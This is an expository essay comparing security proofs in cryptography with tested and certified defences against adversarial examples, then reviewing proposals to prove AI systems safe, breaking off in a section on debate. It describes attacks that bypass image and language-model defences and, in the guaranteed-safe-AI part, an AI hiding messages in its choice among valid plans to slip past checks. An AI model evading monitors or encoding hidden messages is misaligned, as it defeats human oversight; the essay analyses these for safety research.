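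Boaz Barak's *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* says that security proofs are ordinary mathematical proofs and give no more false confidence than proofs in calculus. That is true of the theorems, but vendors do not cite theorems of calculus to show that a product is safe. Koblitz worries about the false confidence that arises when people infer from a theorem that a product is safe. Goldreich's letter says that flawed proofs only show how much careful checking matters. This reply was weak in 2007, when few people checked the long proofs in conference papers, but it is stronger now that computers check the proofs of NIST's main post-quantum standards.

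In 2017 Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot put the critics' point in terms of the philosophy of science. Deduction gives certainty about a mathematical model, but only observation can test whether a system in use behaves like that model. Observation can show that a system is insecure, when someone breaks it, but never that it is secure. A proof therefore cannot replace comparing the model with the system.

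Most defenders would accept this, and it also applies to a track record, since years of failed attacks don't show that a cipher is secure either. With a proof, one at least knows what to compare. In practice, though, as with TLS, often nobody has the job of making the comparison.

### The dispute over HMAC

HMAC is widely used to authenticate messages, including in TLS. The sender hashes the message together with a secret key, then hashes the result with the key again. Hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 process a message block by block, using a smaller function called the compression function to combine each block with a running value of *c* bits, where *c* is 128 for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1.

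The original proof for HMAC, from 1996, assumed among other things that attackers could not find certain collisions, meaning two messages with the same hash. After researchers found collisions in MD5 and a way to find them in SHA-1, Bellare gave a new proof in 2006 that did not need this. It assumes only that the compression function, started from a secret value, looks random. Suppose that an attacker sees tags for *q* messages of up to *r* blocks each. Apart from small terms, the bound on the attacker's advantage is about

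*q*² × *r* × δ,

where δ is the best advantage a tester can get in telling the compression function from a random one, using two queries and about *r* steps. The obvious tester tries *r* keys, which gives δ = *r*/2ᶜ. The bound then reaches 1 when *q* is about 2^(*c*/2)/*r*. For MD5 and messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks (64 megabytes), that is 2⁴⁴ messages, or about 18 trillion.

In 2012 Koblitz and Menezes objected to the value of δ. The tester in Bellare's proof contains the pair of messages most likely to collide under a random key. Such a pair exists, but nobody knows how to find it. If the proof may use testers that nobody can write down, δ must cover all of them, and some do much better than guessing keys.

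Any simple yes-or-no question about the compression function's output on a fixed block, such as whether its first bit is 1, has the answer yes for about half of the 2ᶜ keys. The number is almost never exactly half, just as 10,000 coin tosses typically give about 50 more or fewer heads than 5,000. The typical deviation is around 2^(*c*/2) keys, a fraction 2^(−*c*/2) of the total. A tester with the more common answer built in therefore has an advantage of about 2^(−*c*/2). Finding that answer would take about 2ᶜ steps, but the tester exists whether or not anyone finds it.

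With this δ, the bound reaches 1 when *q* is about 2^(*c*/4)/√*r*. In the MD5 example, the guarantee falls from 2⁴⁴ messages to 2²², or about four million, which a busy server could send in a day.

Bellare replied, in substance, that the theorem is correct and the model standard. In proofs that give exact figures, an "attacker" is any program of a given size and running time, and fixing the best choices in advance is a routine step. The theorem is true in that model, but *r*/2ᶜ is then the wrong value for δ. Koblitz and Menezes showed that a respected theorem, read with the usual figures, had seemed for six years to guarantee far more than it did. They did not show that HMAC is weak, and nobody has an attack with four million messages.

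The critics then made their own mistake in a new theorem for a close relative of HMAC, which they believed gave a better bound. In 2014 Peter Gaži, Krzysztof Pietrzak and Michal Rybár constructed a compression function for which that bound fails. They also gave a simpler proof that uses only testers people can write down and restores a guarantee close to Bellare's original figure. The episode supports the critics' point that experts easily misread bounds. It also supports Goldreich's remedy, since a more careful proof settled the matter.

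### DSA, a standard without a proof

By 2007, according to Damgård, most cryptographic research included a reduction for any scheme it proposed, and researchers would change a scheme until the proof worked. A new protocol without a reduction had become hard to publish at the main conferences. Standards bodies had been less strict. In the early 1990s NIST, advised by the National Security Agency, proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which modified Schnorr's signatures in a way that made their reduction no longer apply.

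In Schnorr's scheme the private key is a number *x*. To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh random *k*, computes *r* = *g*ᵏ modulo a large prime, and hashes the message together with *r* to get *h*. The signature consists of *h* and *s* = *k* + *hx* modulo another prime, *q*. The solver in the proof runs the forger twice with the same *r* but a different hash value. Suppose *q* is 11 and the forger returns *s* = 3 for *h* = 3, and *s* = 6 for *h* = 5. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *k* and leaves 3 = 2*x* modulo 11. So *x* is 7, because 14 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11.

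In DSA the signer hashes only the message, so a forger can choose *r* after seeing the hash, and may choose a different *r* in each run. The two runs then have different unknown values of *k*, and the subtraction no longer gives *x*.

RSA's supporters and other critics of the NSA fought the proposal for months and found no serious defect. Koblitz and Menezes find it amazing that none of them noticed the missing reduction, which they consider more serious than any objection the critics raised. The designers could have kept the reduction with almost no extra computation by hashing *r* with the message. Koblitz and Menezes are the two best-known critics of provable security, but this complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge that they see no value in proofs.

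DSA and its elliptic-curve version have nevertheless lasted for three decades. The well-known breaks came from signers who reused *k*, as Sony did for every signature on its PlayStation 3 software. An attacker can then do the same kind of subtraction as the solver, and this attack would work against Schnorr's scheme too. The missing proof turned out not to indicate a weakness, although nobody could have known that in 1992. Later proofs for the elliptic-curve version rely on stronger idealizations than the proof for Schnorr's scheme.

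### Designs shaped by their proofs

HMQV is the clearest case of a proof making a design worse. Krawczyk published this key agreement protocol in 2005 to improve on MQV, which Menezes had helped to design. MQV had no proof, and in 2001 Burton Kaliski had shown how an attacker could make two users share a key while one of them was wrong about the other's identity. Krawczyk prevented this by hashing the users' identities into the calculation, and he gave a security proof. In MQV, each side also checks that the values it receives belong to the right mathematical group. Krawczyk's proof seemed to work without this step, so he dropped the check and presented the time saved as an advantage.

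Menezes soon found an attack that uses numbers the check would have rejected. It is easiest to see in the version where only one side sends a value. The receiver, Bob, raises that value to the power of his long-term private key *b*. The attacker sends a number whose cube is 1 in the arithmetic they are using, so Bob's result can take only three values, depending on the remainder when *b* is divided by 3. The attacker tries all three against Bob's encrypted reply and learns the remainder. He then uses numbers whose fifth and seventh powers are 1 to learn the remainders for 5 and 7. If the three remainders are 2, 3 and 2, then *b* is 23 plus a multiple of 105. A few more rounds determine *b* completely.

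In a comment on Katz's post, Barak objected that Koblitz prefers the unanalyzed protocol even when the analyzed one is equally fast. With the check restored, HMQV is about as fast as MQV and has the added protection of identities, so Barak has the better case on that comparison. The harm came from removing the check because a proof seemed to make it unnecessary.

Designers who wanted to avoid random oracles sometimes had to accept another doubtful assumption instead. In a signature scheme by Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, the signer hashes the message to a point on an elliptic curve and multiplies it by the private key. The scheme's security proof needs a random oracle. In 2004 Boneh and Xavier Boyen published a scheme whose proof does not, but it assumes that a problem stays hard even when the attacker receives a long list of related values. In 2009 David Jao and Kayo Yoshida showed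 that, on suitable curves, an attacker with enough signatures can use such a list to find the private key. For a 256-bit curve this takes about 2⁵¹ signatures and about 2¹⁰² steps, instead of the 2¹²⁸ steps that the usual methods need. A signer producing a million signatures a second would need about 70 years to supply them, so the loss is small in practice, but the attack applies to the assumption that replaced the random oracle.

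### What NIST asked for

When NIST called for post-quantum schemes in 2016, it did not require security proofs, though it said it would consider any that submitters provided. It adopted the theorists' definitions, however. For general-purpose encryption, it named chosen-ciphertext security as the goal and said it was using the definition to specify which attacks it would treat as relevant. NIST's position is close to Goldreich's view that the definitions matter most, though he also insists that a proof must follow.

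In a 2023 paper, Bernstein examined the 69 submissions that NIST accepted in 2017. He counted a submission as broken if its smallest version had turned out to be easier to break than AES-128. By that measure, 48% of the 69 were broken. Of the 48 that were not broken in the first round, a quarter were broken later, compared with 36% of those NIST picked for the second round. Attackers concentrate on the schemes still in the competition, which probably explains part of the difference, but the count gives little reason to think that NIST's early choices were safer than the rest.

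Goldreich wrote in 2006 that schemes based on intuition had failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and rigorous analysis. Bernstein's overall figures do not show whether he was right, because they do not separate submissions with reductions from those without. Individual cases support both sides. SIKE and MQDSS had proofs but were broken, SIKE because its assumption was false and MQDSS because its reduction was loose. Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, had no reduction from a general, well-studied problem. In 2022 Ward Beullens recovered a key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop.

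Setting a scheme's parameters by its security proof can make its keys much larger, as happened with qTESLA, a lattice signature scheme submitted to NIST. Its designers at first offered two kinds of parameters, some chosen by estimating the best known attacks and others large enough for the proof to guarantee the claimed security. In 2019 they dropped the first kind, leaving versions with public keys of nearly 15,000 bytes or more, over ten times the size of the smaller keys of its rival Dilithium. NIST eliminated qTESLA in 2020, largely because of its performance. Dilithium's designers had used a reduction to guide the structure of their scheme and cryptanalysis to set its key sizes, and NIST made it a standard.

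## Tested and certified defences in machine learning

Since about 2013, machine-learning researchers have been designing defences and trying to break each other's, mostly for programs that recognise images. They have justified confidence in these defences in the same two ways as cryptographers. Most designers rely on the fact that known attacks on their defence have failed. Others offer a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no change to the input up to a stated size alters the output.

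### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, so that it looks the same to people but the classifier mislabels it. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Nicholas Carlini shows a tabby cat that a leading model labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change, the model was 99% confident that the picture showed guacamole.

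Tiny changes can fool a classifier because a picture has many pixels, and an attacker can choose the changes so that they all shift the result in the same direction. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture, which run from 0 to 1, by +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "dog" if the total is positive. An attacker who knows the signs moves every value by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the total, which falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only 0.017. A classifier can therefore do well on pictures with random noise and still be easy to fool deliberately.

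Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can find the right direction with the method developers use for training. Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. At each step he computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the error. He then moves the pixels slightly and trims any change that exceeds the permitted size.

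A defence has to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence, for the same reason that Kerckhoffs assumed the enemy knows the cipher. If an older attack fails against a new defence, the defence may have blocked only that attack.

### Defences that fell

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless.

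A defence might round every pixel value to one decimal place before the network sees it. Changing a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack program has no direction to follow. Pictures that fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues ran each picture through the real defence but computed the gradient as if a step like this left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true. Against defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

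"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) tested nine defences for image classifiers. Its attacks broke six of them completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke a seventh partly. The other two used adversarial training, in which developers attack their own network during training and teach it to label the altered pictures correctly. The better of these two still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack, on a task where an ordinary network gets 95% right when it isn't attacked.

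Designers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most added no robustness. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, but many of these had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied to them, and all accepted that the attacks worked.

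The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks that got past twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026 proceedings) describes even the original problem of defending against small changes to pictures as still largely unsolved.

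### An impossible result

Reviewers have accepted results that a few lines of reasoning would have ruled out. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) discusses a defence published at a top computer-security conference. Its designers tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and reported over 60% accuracy against an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.5.

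Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every picture in the set into the same mid-grey square. The classifier has to give all these squares the same label, and because the ten digits are about equally common, it will be right about 10% of the time. No defence can do better, so the reported 60% accuracy must come from a mistake in the test.

The paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% with one, which was another warning sign because an attacker can always choose to do nothing. Carlini changed one line of the test code and the accuracy fell to 0%. The designers sent two rounds of repairs, and each time he broke the new version by changing or removing one line. A paper at the previous year's conference had reported results for pixel changes of up to 2.5, although the largest possible change is 1.

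Reviewers of cryptographic proofs often don't read the appendix, but these errors were in the main figures. A defence should fail completely once an attacker is allowed to change the input enough. If a paper still reports high accuracy at that point, its attack was too weak to test the defence.

### Carlini's comparison with AES

Carlini's *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, a set of slides from about 2022, compares the record of broken defences with that of symmetric cryptography. He says symmetric cryptography took less than six years to reach a point where "AES is basically perfect". More than six years into the work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

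The comparison of timing is too favourable to cryptography, because entrants in the short AES competition had already learned from two decades of public attacks on DES and its successors, most of which were broken. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini himself says that people first spent about 30 years breaking ciphers. The slowdown in progress on images is a better reason for concern. In his talk to alignment researchers, he showed that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off for about four years. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have reached about 90%.

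One possible explanation is that researchers never agreed on what they were defending against. *Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations* (2018) gives two definitions of an adversarial example. The first, an input crafted to fool a network, is correct but hard to state mathematically. The second, a misclassified input within a fixed distance of an ordinary one, is easy to state but leaves out many attacks. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, concluded "We are crypto pre-Shannon", comparing the field to cryptography before it could define secrecy. But the thirteen defences failed under the second definition, which is precise, so the lack of a better definition cannot fully explain their failure.

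Machine-learning defences also have almost no security margin. Carlini's 2019 talk, using a comparison by David Evans, puts an attacker's chance of success against a good cipher at 2⁻¹²⁸ and says cryptographers call the cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. For a machine-learning defence, the corresponding chances are one half (2⁻¹) and certainty (2⁰). In practice cryptographers tolerate small losses, and they kept AES after a slightly faster attack was found in 2011. A cipher designer can add rounds to widen the margin, but nobody has found a comparable addition to a classifier that doesn't reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

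Carlini gives a related reason in the interview. A cipher only has to resist attack, while a classifier has to be useful first. A classifier may learn to tell cats from dogs by the fine texture of their fur, which works well on ordinary photographs. An attacker can then change the texture without changing the animal's shape. If the developers stop the classifier from using texture, it loses information that helped it get the right answer. This is consistent with the finding that adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary inputs, although Carlini presents the idea as a useful intuition, not a settled theory.

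The last explanation is that neither designers nor outsiders get much credit for breaking defences. Carlini points out that a designer who breaks her own defence has nothing to publish. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, quotes a reviewer who criticised the paper on thirteen broken defences because its attacks used existing techniques. In the AES competition, by contrast, each team gained by breaking a rival's design. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), outsiders have nevertheless broken more than 50 defences from leading conferences, but the cost of running large language models will discourage them from testing defences for those models. The team that broke the twelve language-model defences included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that can afford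 this.

Poor incentives explain why weak defences get published and stay unchallenged, but not why so few strong ones exist, since defences for images are easy to test and Carlini says he can check a defence in two days. The lack of a security margin seems to matter more than incentives.

### Randomised smoothing

Carlini's 2021 talk names two kinds of defence that have survived, adversarial training and certified defences. Certified defences come with a proof, and the best-known method is randomised smoothing. Researchers had proved weaker guarantees for it before *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight one.

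The method starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. To label a picture, the defender makes many copies of it and adds random noise to every pixel value of every copy. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels all the copies, and the smoothed classifier answers with the most common label. Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*B the probability that it gets the second most common. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change to the picture shorter than

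*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The length of a change, or its ℓ₂ norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, *R* is about 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

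The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with these percentages. For an attack in a given direction, this is the one that labels as "dog" exactly the 10% of the original picture's noisy copies that lie furthest in that direction. Along any one direction the noise is a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5, so its top 10% begins 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, at a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the picture by 0.3, the bell curve moves with it, and 75% of the copies still fall on the "cat" side. At 0.64 the centre of the curve reaches the border between "cat" and "dog", and the vote is tied. No other base classifier with the same percentages gives the attacker more "dog" votes, so no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the answer.

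This argument holds for any network, however large or poorly understood. It also does not assume that any computational problem is hard, so in that respect it resembles the proof for the one-time pad more than the reductions behind practical encryption. Even an adaptive attacker with unlimited computing power cannot change the answer by moving the picture less than the certified radius. The user can rely on the certificate without having the original picture. If she receives a picture with a certified radius of 0.64, and an attacker moved it by less than that, the original would have received the same answer.

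In practice nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore had the network label 100 noisy copies of each picture to find the leading label, then 100,000 more to get a figure that *p*A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If the network labels 90,000 of those copies "cat", that figure is about 0.897, and the radius shrinks slightly, to 0.63. For each picture there is up to a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. If the network labels most of the noisy copies of a cat "guacamole", the method certifies that wrong label.

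### What a certificate costs

The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The third column shows how many photographs the classifier labels correctly and certifies up to the stated length.

| Length of change | Noise (σ) | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
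| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

An undefended network that Athalye and colleagues used is 78% accurate when it isn't under attack. More noise lets the defender certify larger changes, but it also hides details that the network needs. The margin is missing here too, and the designer can look up in a table how much accuracy would be lost by adding one.

Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet test set would take more than 1,500 processor-hours, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them. An answer without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100.

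### Attacks outside the ball

The proof covers only the ball of pictures within a distance *R* of a given picture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no better guarantee is possible from the percentages alone, because for any change longer than *R*, some base classifier with the same percentages would give a different answer. A particular network may resist longer changes, but the certificate cannot prove it.

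The balls are small. A change of length 1.0 can alter a single pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). An attacker who changes all of them by 8 levels, a common limit in tests of defences, makes a change of length 12. Even the largest radius in the table covers only about 2 levels per value if the attacker changes them all. A sticker on a road sign or a different camera angle will usually be outside the ball too.

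An attacker can also move a picture to just inside the edge of the ball, where the program that gives ordinary answers will often refuse to respond. It refuses when the vote is close, because it might otherwise report the wrong winner by chance. The attacker cannot make "dog" win inside the ball, but he can make "cat" win only narrowly. Refusals hardly matter for sorting photos, but they are a problem for a car that needs to read a road sign. Cohen and colleagues point out that one could prove a version of the theorem that guarantees a clear majority, but it would certify a smaller radius.

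The mismatch between the proved ball and the expected attack also appears in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to a language model that detects intruders in network traffic. It compares certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius with accuracy under attacks that may change every feature by that same amount. If an attacker changed each of 64 features by 0.25, the total change would have an ℓ₂ length of 2, eight times the radius. The paper acknowledges this and calls the comparison a consistency check. The classifier's accuracy under attack exceeded its certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but the attackers had prepared their inputs against a different model, so the gap is weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker.

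### Certified defences in 2026

Some recent work reduces the computation needed for certificates. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then corrects its predictions using a set of examples so that the radii are right with high probability. Such corrections usually guarantee a success rate over pictures similar to the examples. When an attacker may choose the pictures, this is weaker than a guarantee for each picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a simplified model of the network. It reports certificates nearly ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing.

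Other researchers have changed the shape of the ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise that differs between pixels, which stretches the ball, and several negative results on the limits of smoothing. When the size of a change is measured by summing the changes to each pixel, the strongest older method in the laplace-bridged paper, from 2020, certifies 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 29% at a radius of 3.

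Extending certificates to language models is harder because nobody knows which changes to the input a certificate should cover. A small change to a picture of a cat should leave its label the same, so distance from the original is a reasonable starting point for images. But a developer who wants a chatbot never to give instructions for a weapon has to consider every possible request, however it is worded. Rando and colleagues add that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. If any prompt that produces harmful text counts as a successful attack, so does asking the model to repeat a harmful paragraph the user has already written. They see little hope of principled defences while both the attacks and the goal remain undefined.

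## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

A certificate for an image classifier covers one image and those within a small distance of it. Some researchers want proofs about what a whole AI system does in the world, for example that it never helps anyone make a bioweapon. Such a proof would need the same parts as a proof in cryptography: a description of the system, a definition of harm, assumptions and a theorem.

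### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in a 1998 thesis. With this method, a program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy some specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

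An untrusted AI system can write both a program and its proof, and people only have to trust the proof checker. This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for one widely used proof language takes about 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro want such checks built into hardware. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under their scheme, the processors would run only certified programs, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would start without a proof of safety.

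Here the system description is a mathematical model of the program and the hardware, the definition is the specification, and the theorem is that the program meets the specification. The theorem assumes that the chips behave as modelled even when someone tampers with them, and that nobody can forge the digital signatures the hardware checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to write a specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who guesses or steals a password has valid credentials, so a system proven to meet this specification could still let him read the files. They mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles would launch only with the right code would have been correct but nearly worthless, because the code was so easy to guess.

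They also write that however intelligent an AI system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". But forging a signature is not provably impossible, because a valid signature exists for every message and only the difficulty of finding it stops a forger. The guarantee is therefore conditional on that difficulty, like those in cryptography.

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and then prove things about the code, because they consider the inner workings of large networks too messy for proofs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this among its research directions and gives an example of its limits. A physicist can usually write a program for steering a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother the way she does. Much of a language model's usefulness may come from knowledge of the second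 kind, which its holder cannot write out as code. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that tools for studying networks from outside will extract this knowledge. They concede that a system able to write out all its own knowledge as code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control.

### Safe programs without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. By this theorem, a statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Since real computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it.

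The theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and the only proof might require checking all of them. Whether a violation exists also matters less than how hard it is to find. Anyone could read an AES message by trying keys until one works, but people use AES anyway because the search would take too long.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers programs with no limit on memory. A gatekeeper reads a program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Every approval needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper approves all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

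One of his examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. The general proof replaces the conjecture with the question of whether an arbitrary computation ever stops. A complete rulebook would confirm every computation that runs forever, which no procedure can do. If the rules cover only a program's first million steps, a machine can always decide, but in the worst case it has to run the program for about that long.

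This is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because a gatekeeper is allowed to reject safe programs. Pérez-Acle instead proposes a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Programmers who want approval can write programs simple enough to prove safe. Difficult cases were rare in his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, and they seem to come mainly from adversaries. Someone vetting code from an untrusted AI system may be facing an adversary, and should reject any program that lacks a safety proof.

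### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more flexible programme. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their definition, a guaranteed safe system has a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
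- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of failure.

The main assumption is that the world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would give. Verifiers are ranked from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Automated attempts to provoke failures, a common way of testing AI systems, reach about level 4 or 5, and strong guarantees start at level 8. The highest-ranked specification would cover everything people might want in every context, but nobody knows how to write it.

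A world model can be useful without being exact. If it specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof that covers every temperature below 50 does not depend on the exact value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing the things a person might do and requiring safety in every case. This makes systems more cautious, and a car that must be safe whatever any pedestrian does may never start moving.

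The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that the system is safe in the model, it is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a thousand, this is about 0.90 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over a million steps needs an ε of about one in 100 million.

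Like δ in the proof for counter mode, ε has to come from evidence outside the proof. Cryptanalysts have attacked AES for a quarter of a century, but a new world model has no such record. The value of ε can also depend on the system under test. A planner that searches hard for actions the model rates as safe will tend to find those the model has rated wrongly.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software. Self-driving cars also come with no proof that they will not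 crash, even though developers have spent heavily on them.

Biology is even harder to model. Dickson says the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the proposals' requirements to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

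Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety often depends on a narrower question. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell by acting on the proteins at the cell's surface. This would not require simulating a human body. The test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is too hard for current science.

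This answers the objection about prediction well, but it replaces "harmful" with "able to enter a cell". Dickson had already mentioned another danger, that someone might use gene-editing tools to insert a sequence into human DNA. A proof about cell entry would not cover that, just as the 2011 proof for TLS did not cover timing.

Dickson also says that most advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied in a comment that the specification may allow a stated probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for this in their paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro's claims are much closer to the view Dickson criticizes.

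Dickson expects any guarantees to hold only over short periods. Ammann thinks this could be enough. An advanced controller can run alongside a simple backup that engineers trust, and the verifier only has to prove that for the next two steps the backup could still recover. If it cannot prove this, the backup takes over. Each proof becomes easier, but the chance that the world model is wrong somewhere still grows with every step. Ammann therefore adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup if they differ. This suits a power grid, which has safe states to return to. It helps less where one wrong action can do permanent damage before the monitor detects the mismatch.

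A capable system might also hide something in an answer that passes the check, for example by encoding a message in its choice among many valid plans. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For problems with many solutions, designers could limit how much information the choice carries.

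Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI does not suit problems that depend on what individual people do, or chatbots, because nobody can specify safety for something as open as natural language. Ammann considers it suited to power grids, supply chains and critical software, and sees it as a way to contain a powerful system and still get useful work from it, not as an alignment method that gives the system good goals. Hatfield-Dodds largely agrees on this point, favouring verified software and saying only that it cannot replace other work on AI safety.

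Dalrymple and colleagues' general defence is that every approach relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Defenders of cryptographic proofs say the same about definitions. In both cases, stating the assumptions helps only if somebody compares them with the real system.

### Debate

AI safety via debate comes closest to a reduction, and it applies to language models. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for training systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the copy that the judge believes. The three researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

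"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with a theorem about idealised debates. A judge who can only check a written solution can settle problems in the class NP. For example, a correctly coloured map proves that three colours are enough for that map. A judge who watches two perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

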